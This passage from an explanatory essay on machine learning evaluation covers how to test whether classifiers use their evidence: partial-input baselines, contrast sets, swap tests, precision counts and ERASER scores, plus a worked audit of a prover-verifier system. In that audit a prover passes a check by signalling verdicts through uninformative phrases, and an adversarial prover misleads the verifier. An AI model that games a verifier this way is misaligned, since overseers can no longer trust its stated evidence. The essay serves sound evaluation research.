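| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
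| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so the words don't help a model that receives only one of the sentences, but a model that receives both can get every label right from the code words alone.

Real data contain milder versions of this problem. When Feng and colleagues also gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, solving 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the noun "camera" was enough to produce the correct label, contradiction. The most similar training pairs mostly had captions about children smiling at a camera. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because a camera does not contradict crying. But the noun comes from the premise, and children in front of a camera usually smile, so part of the gain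 may come from weak but real evidence.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, dispute the usual reading of a high baseline score. They chose pairs that a simple model could label correctly and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", for example, they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara. RoBERTa, a language model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, labelled about 73% of the 300 rewritten pairs correctly. A word-counting model that also received both sentences labelled 16% correctly. They conclude that high baseline scores are "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a model might be ignoring the premise but the score does not prove it.

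Their title overstates their results. RoBERTa scored 91% on ordinary pairs but only 42% on pairs rewritten from neutral to entailment. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) found that BERT's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 54.3% when crowd workers rewrote the premises. A hypothesis-only model scored 15.4% on the rewritten pairs, because its cues now pointed to the wrong label. BERT's score was about midway between that figure, which comes from ignoring the premise, and the 90.4% expected if it used the premise as well as it seemed to on the original pairs.

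The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out that a high baseline score does not identify the cue either. Sometimes the labels are at fault. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks that ask a model to find the step where an AI agent's task went wrong. On one of them, τ-bench, replaying the run confirmed a decisive step for only 11.1% of the failures. The other failures are labeled by convention, usually at the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step does very well. On the confirmed failures alone, predictions based on position were hardly better than guessing.

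### Swapping the evidence

A more direct test of whether a model uses its evidence is to replace the evidence and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* describes an automatic version. It takes pairs that the model has labelled entailment or contradiction, replaces each premise with one from another random pair, and counts how often the answer changes. Two unrelated sentences are almost always neutral, so a model that uses the premise should nearly always change its answer.

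How often models changed their answers did not track the baseline scores. On MNLI, where hypothesis-only models scored up to 61.7%, eleven of twelve models changed between 64% and 82% of their answers. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about passages, a model trained on unrelated passages with the answer pasted in scored 98.5%, yet models trained on the real passages changed at least 97.6% of their answers when the passage and question no longer matched.

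Accuracy was no guide either. With nine solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy on MNLI rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, but the share of answers the model changed fell from 92.9% to 62.0%.

Swapping in a random premise catches models that ignore the evidence, but not models that use it superficially. Random premises share few words with the hypothesis, so a model that only checks for word overlap would pass. The test also works only if the swap changes the right answer. In SNLI it often does not, because many captions mention "a man" and readers assume it is the same man. Only 70% of 50 swapped SNLI pairs were neutral, so the researchers left SNLI out.

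### Editing the evidence

Small edits that change the right answer are a harder test, because the topic and most of the words stay the same. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts, mostly the datasets' creators, edit test examples from ten datasets this way. An original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and *consistency* is the share of sets in which the model gets every example right.

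| Dataset | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| NLVR2 (statements about two pictures) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

With two possible labels, a model that ignores the edit gives both versions the same answer and gets one of them wrong, so its consistency is 0%. On IMDb, BERT got 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones wrong, which adds up to 22.0%, and 22.2% of the pairs contained an error. If the 6.2% also holds for the reviews the experts edited, the two versions of a review were hardly ever both misclassified, so BERT gave the same verdict before and after the edit in about 22% of the pairs. People did about equally well on both versions (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews were not simply harder.

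Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. They can reveal that a model relies on the wrong thing, but a model that passes may still do so, because nobody can write every relevant edit.

A test that moves a cue can also miss a model's dependence on it by counting only the answers that follow the cue. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied models that read the log of a failed AI agent and name the faulty step. In 310 of 311 logs from one agent, the written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, a side effect of how the benchmark's builders had inserted the errors. Models fine-tuned on these logs named the right step at least 99.7% of the time. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, up to the last step, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. But at most 8.4% of the answers moved to the new stopping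 point, so counting only those answers would have missed the dependence. The same text lowered the accuracy of a classifier that could not detect the stopping point by only 9 points, so the extra text alone does not explain the larger losses.

Edited examples can also serve as training data. Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers edit film reviews to reverse their verdicts, with as few changes as possible. The workers left words such as "horror" and "romantic" in place, so these words no longer predicted the verdict once the original and edited reviews were combined. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews after training on the combined set, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of unedited reviews.

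The benefit did not carry over to SNLI. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that training on edited data was no better than training on unedited data of similar size, and sometimes made models less robust. Edits can also leave traces of their own. BERT could tell Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A model trained on such edits may have learned to recognise them, so an auditor should use edits that the model has not trained on.

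### Counting how often a feature occurs in each class

Counting measures precision itself, so it exposes uninformative evidence regardless of why the system scored well. However, two shortcuts spoil the count.

A test can miss uninformative evidence if it counts only the inputs for which the selector *showed* the feature, which would make the sea look like perfect evidence for a boat. It can also miss such evidence if it pools similar features, such as all the fish, because pooling hides asymmetric co-occurrence. Pooling is tempting when individual features are rare.

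Wäldchen and colleagues found that all 13 images containing one MNIST pattern were fours, but even this count gives only a rough estimate of the pattern's precision. The image that supplied the pattern always counts in its favour, which leaves 12 independent images. If the true precision were 0.78, all 12 would still be fours about one time in 20, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05.

If a feature never recurs, as with most patches of a photograph, the count is one out of one, which doesn't show whether the feature is informative. The precision bound doesn't show this either, because κ is unknown.

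Counting also gives a misleadingly bad result when the evidence matters only in combination with something else, as an SNLI caption does.

### Data from another source

Testing on new data exposes a shortcut if the shortcut fails on that data but the genuine link between evidence and answer still holds. Collecting more data in the same way would not help.

Xu and Gao's results for AFTraj, another set of failed agent runs, show how much the source can matter. They compared GPT-4.1, which reads the whole log up to the current step, with a simple classifier that reads each step by itself. Each found the faulty step in 82 of 163 runs.

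| | Errors inserted by researchers (108 runs) | Agents' own errors (55 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

The tie depends on the benchmark's mix of inserted errors and errors the agents made themselves. The classifier leads by 17.6 points on the first kind and trails by 34.5 points on the second, so the two are level when inserted errors make up 34.5/(17.6 + 34.5) ≈ 66% of the runs. That is almost exactly their share in the benchmark.

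The classifier's drop from 65.7% to 20.0% suggests a shortcut that works only on inserted errors, but the two groups also contain different tasks. All the coding failures, for example, were inserted. Among the 68 runs on agentic tasks, the drop was 12.5 points instead of 45.7 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A fall in accuracy on new data may therefore come from a change of task.

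### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The ERASER benchmark's two scores compare the model's confidence with and without the evidence. They can show that the model did not use the evidence, but not that the evidence is bad. If a model labels a pair "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping" and highlights that word, its confidence stays high with the word alone and drops without it, so both scores are good even though the model ignored the caption.

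The scores also depend on how the model processes text with words removed. A few isolated words are unlike anything in its training data, so a drop in confidence may reflect the unfamiliar input.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether good sufficiency identifies evidence that models can learn from. They used four small language models and human highlights from six text datasets. If a highlight alone nearly determines the answer, one might expect a model to learn easily which words belong to it, and to classify better after being trained to attend to them.

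The results supported neither expectation. Sufficiency was unrelated to how well models learned to find the highlighted words. The clearest sign of a link between sufficiency and the gain in classification was a correlation of −0.49 for BERT. This is in the expected direction, since lower sufficiency values are better, but it rests on six data points and is not significant (p = 0.33).

Kamp and colleagues also expected models to classify texts with good sufficiency more accurately, but often found the reverse. On one task, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the 10% of texts with the worst sufficiency than on the 10% with the best. They conclude that the sufficiency score measures the influence of the surrounding text more than the strength of the highlight.

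This last result may follow largely from the formula, which subtracts a label's probability given the highlight from its probability given the full text. Kamp and colleagues' illustration uses the correct label. A value of −0.8 is then possible only if the model gives that label a probability of at most 0.2 from the full text, so its answer must be wrong, while +0.8 requires a probability of at least 0.8, so its answer must be right. The 62-point gap is therefore weak evidence about the highlights. This objection does not affect the finding that sufficiency is barely related to what models learn, though that finding comes from small models.

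### Which test catches which property

In the table, "yes" means that the test gives a bad result when a system scores high because of the property. The examples come from earlier sections.

| Dataset property | Partial-input baseline | Swap or edit | Precision count | Another source | Sufficiency and comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features common to both classes (sea and sky) | Sometimes. The unselected part often still predicts the class, but not if the code splits a combination such as "not good". | Rarely. Merlin sees the edited picture and switches his signal. | Yes. As many island pictures as boat pictures contain sea. | No. Other collections also contain sea and sky. | No. Arthur has learned the code and is confident from the patch alone. |
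| Asymmetric co-occurrence (fish and fruit) | No. Without the evidence, 12 of the 14 pictures are empty. | No. If a single fruit replaces a single fish, Arthur's answer changes, and correctly so. | Yes, for separate counts. Each fish occurs once in each class. | Only if crowded pictures are more common there. | No. One fish is enough for a confident answer. |
| Spurious correlation in the evidence (water for "boat") | Yes, if the baseline receives only the background. It then predicts "boat" without a boat. | Yes. The answer changes when the water disappears, but the boat is still there. | No. Water really has a precision of 95% in the dataset. | Yes, if boats and water go together less often there. | No. The classifier does rely on the water. |
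| Annotation artifact outside the evidence ("sleeping" in the hypothesis, with the caption as evidence) | Yes. The hypothesis alone predicts the label, though the model may not rely on it. | Yes. The answer stays the same when a new caption makes it wrong. | No. The caption's precision is 1/3 whether or not the model reads it. | Only if the writers there had different habits. | Comprehensiveness does. The answer hardly changes without the caption. |
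| Answer available without the cited document | Yes. The model is right without the document, though it may still have read it. | Yes, if the edited document contradicts what the model remembers. | No. The count does not involve the model's memory. | Only if the facts there are too recent for the model to know. | Comprehensiveness does, but it is also low if the model used a document it did not need. |

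Only counting reliably catches the first two properties, and it is the test that photographs and long texts usually rule out.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A city uses a Merlin-Arthur system to sort building inspection reports into "safe" and "unsafe". Merlin reads the whole report and shows Arthur one phrase. The system also displays that phrase next to its answer as evidence. An auditor has 1,000 test reports from each class.

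*Completeness and soundness are both 95% in each class.* Arthur is right about 1,900 of the 2,000 reports, and this particular Morgana misleads him on 100. With κ = α = 1, the bound would guarantee an average precision of at least 0.90. But the auditor knows neither κ nor α, and if κ/α were 19, the bound would be only 0.45, which guarantees nothing useful. The auditor can conclude that the answers are usually right, but not that the phrases support them.

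For the partial-input baseline, the auditor deletes the inspectors' findings from every report and trains a model on the remaining text, such as the header and stock phrases. The model scores 58%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the remaining text predicts the label only weakly, at least for this model. This low score doesn't show that the evidence is informative, because a code uses phrases that are common in both classes, and such phrases don't help a baseline.

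In a swap test, an engineer rewrites the findings in 200 reports so that the right answer changes, and leaves everything else alone. The system gives the new right answer in 186 of them. As a control, the engineer rewords the original findings without changing their meaning, and the answer changes in only six reports. The auditor can conclude that the answers depend on the findings. But the displayed phrase may not be what conveys that information, since Merlin reads the findings and could signal the verdict instead.

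*The recount of precision finds such a signal.* For the 1,000 unsafe reports, the counts are as follows.

| Phrase that Merlin shows | Reports for which he shows it | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| "See page 2", which occurs in 400 unsafe and 300 safe reports | 400 | 400/700 ≈ 0.57 |
| Named defects, such as "cracked beam" | 350 | 0.97 on average |
| Phrases that occur in no other report | 250 | unknown |

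The counts for the safe reports are the mirror image, with "routine visit" in place of "see page 2". The auditor can draw three conclusions:

- For 40% of the reports, the evidence is almost worthless. A precision of 0.57 amounts to about 0.015 bits.
- The guarantee of 0.90 is false for this system. Even if every phrase in the last row had a precision of 1, the average would be 0.4 × 0.57 + 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.82.
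- The soundness score is too high. Arthur answers "unsafe" to "see page 2", which 300 of the 1,000 safe reports contain. A Morgana who tried every phrase would mislead him on at least those 300, so soundness would be at most 70%. The Morgana in the test misled him on only 50.

The auditor should therefore ask the city to retrain Arthur against a Morgana who tries every phrase, and then repeat the recount. An engineer has to judge the phrases that occur only once, since counting can't test them. The engineer also has to judge the named defects. Their precision of 0.97 shows that they predict the label in this city's reports, but only someone who understands buildings can say that a cracked beam makes one unsafe.
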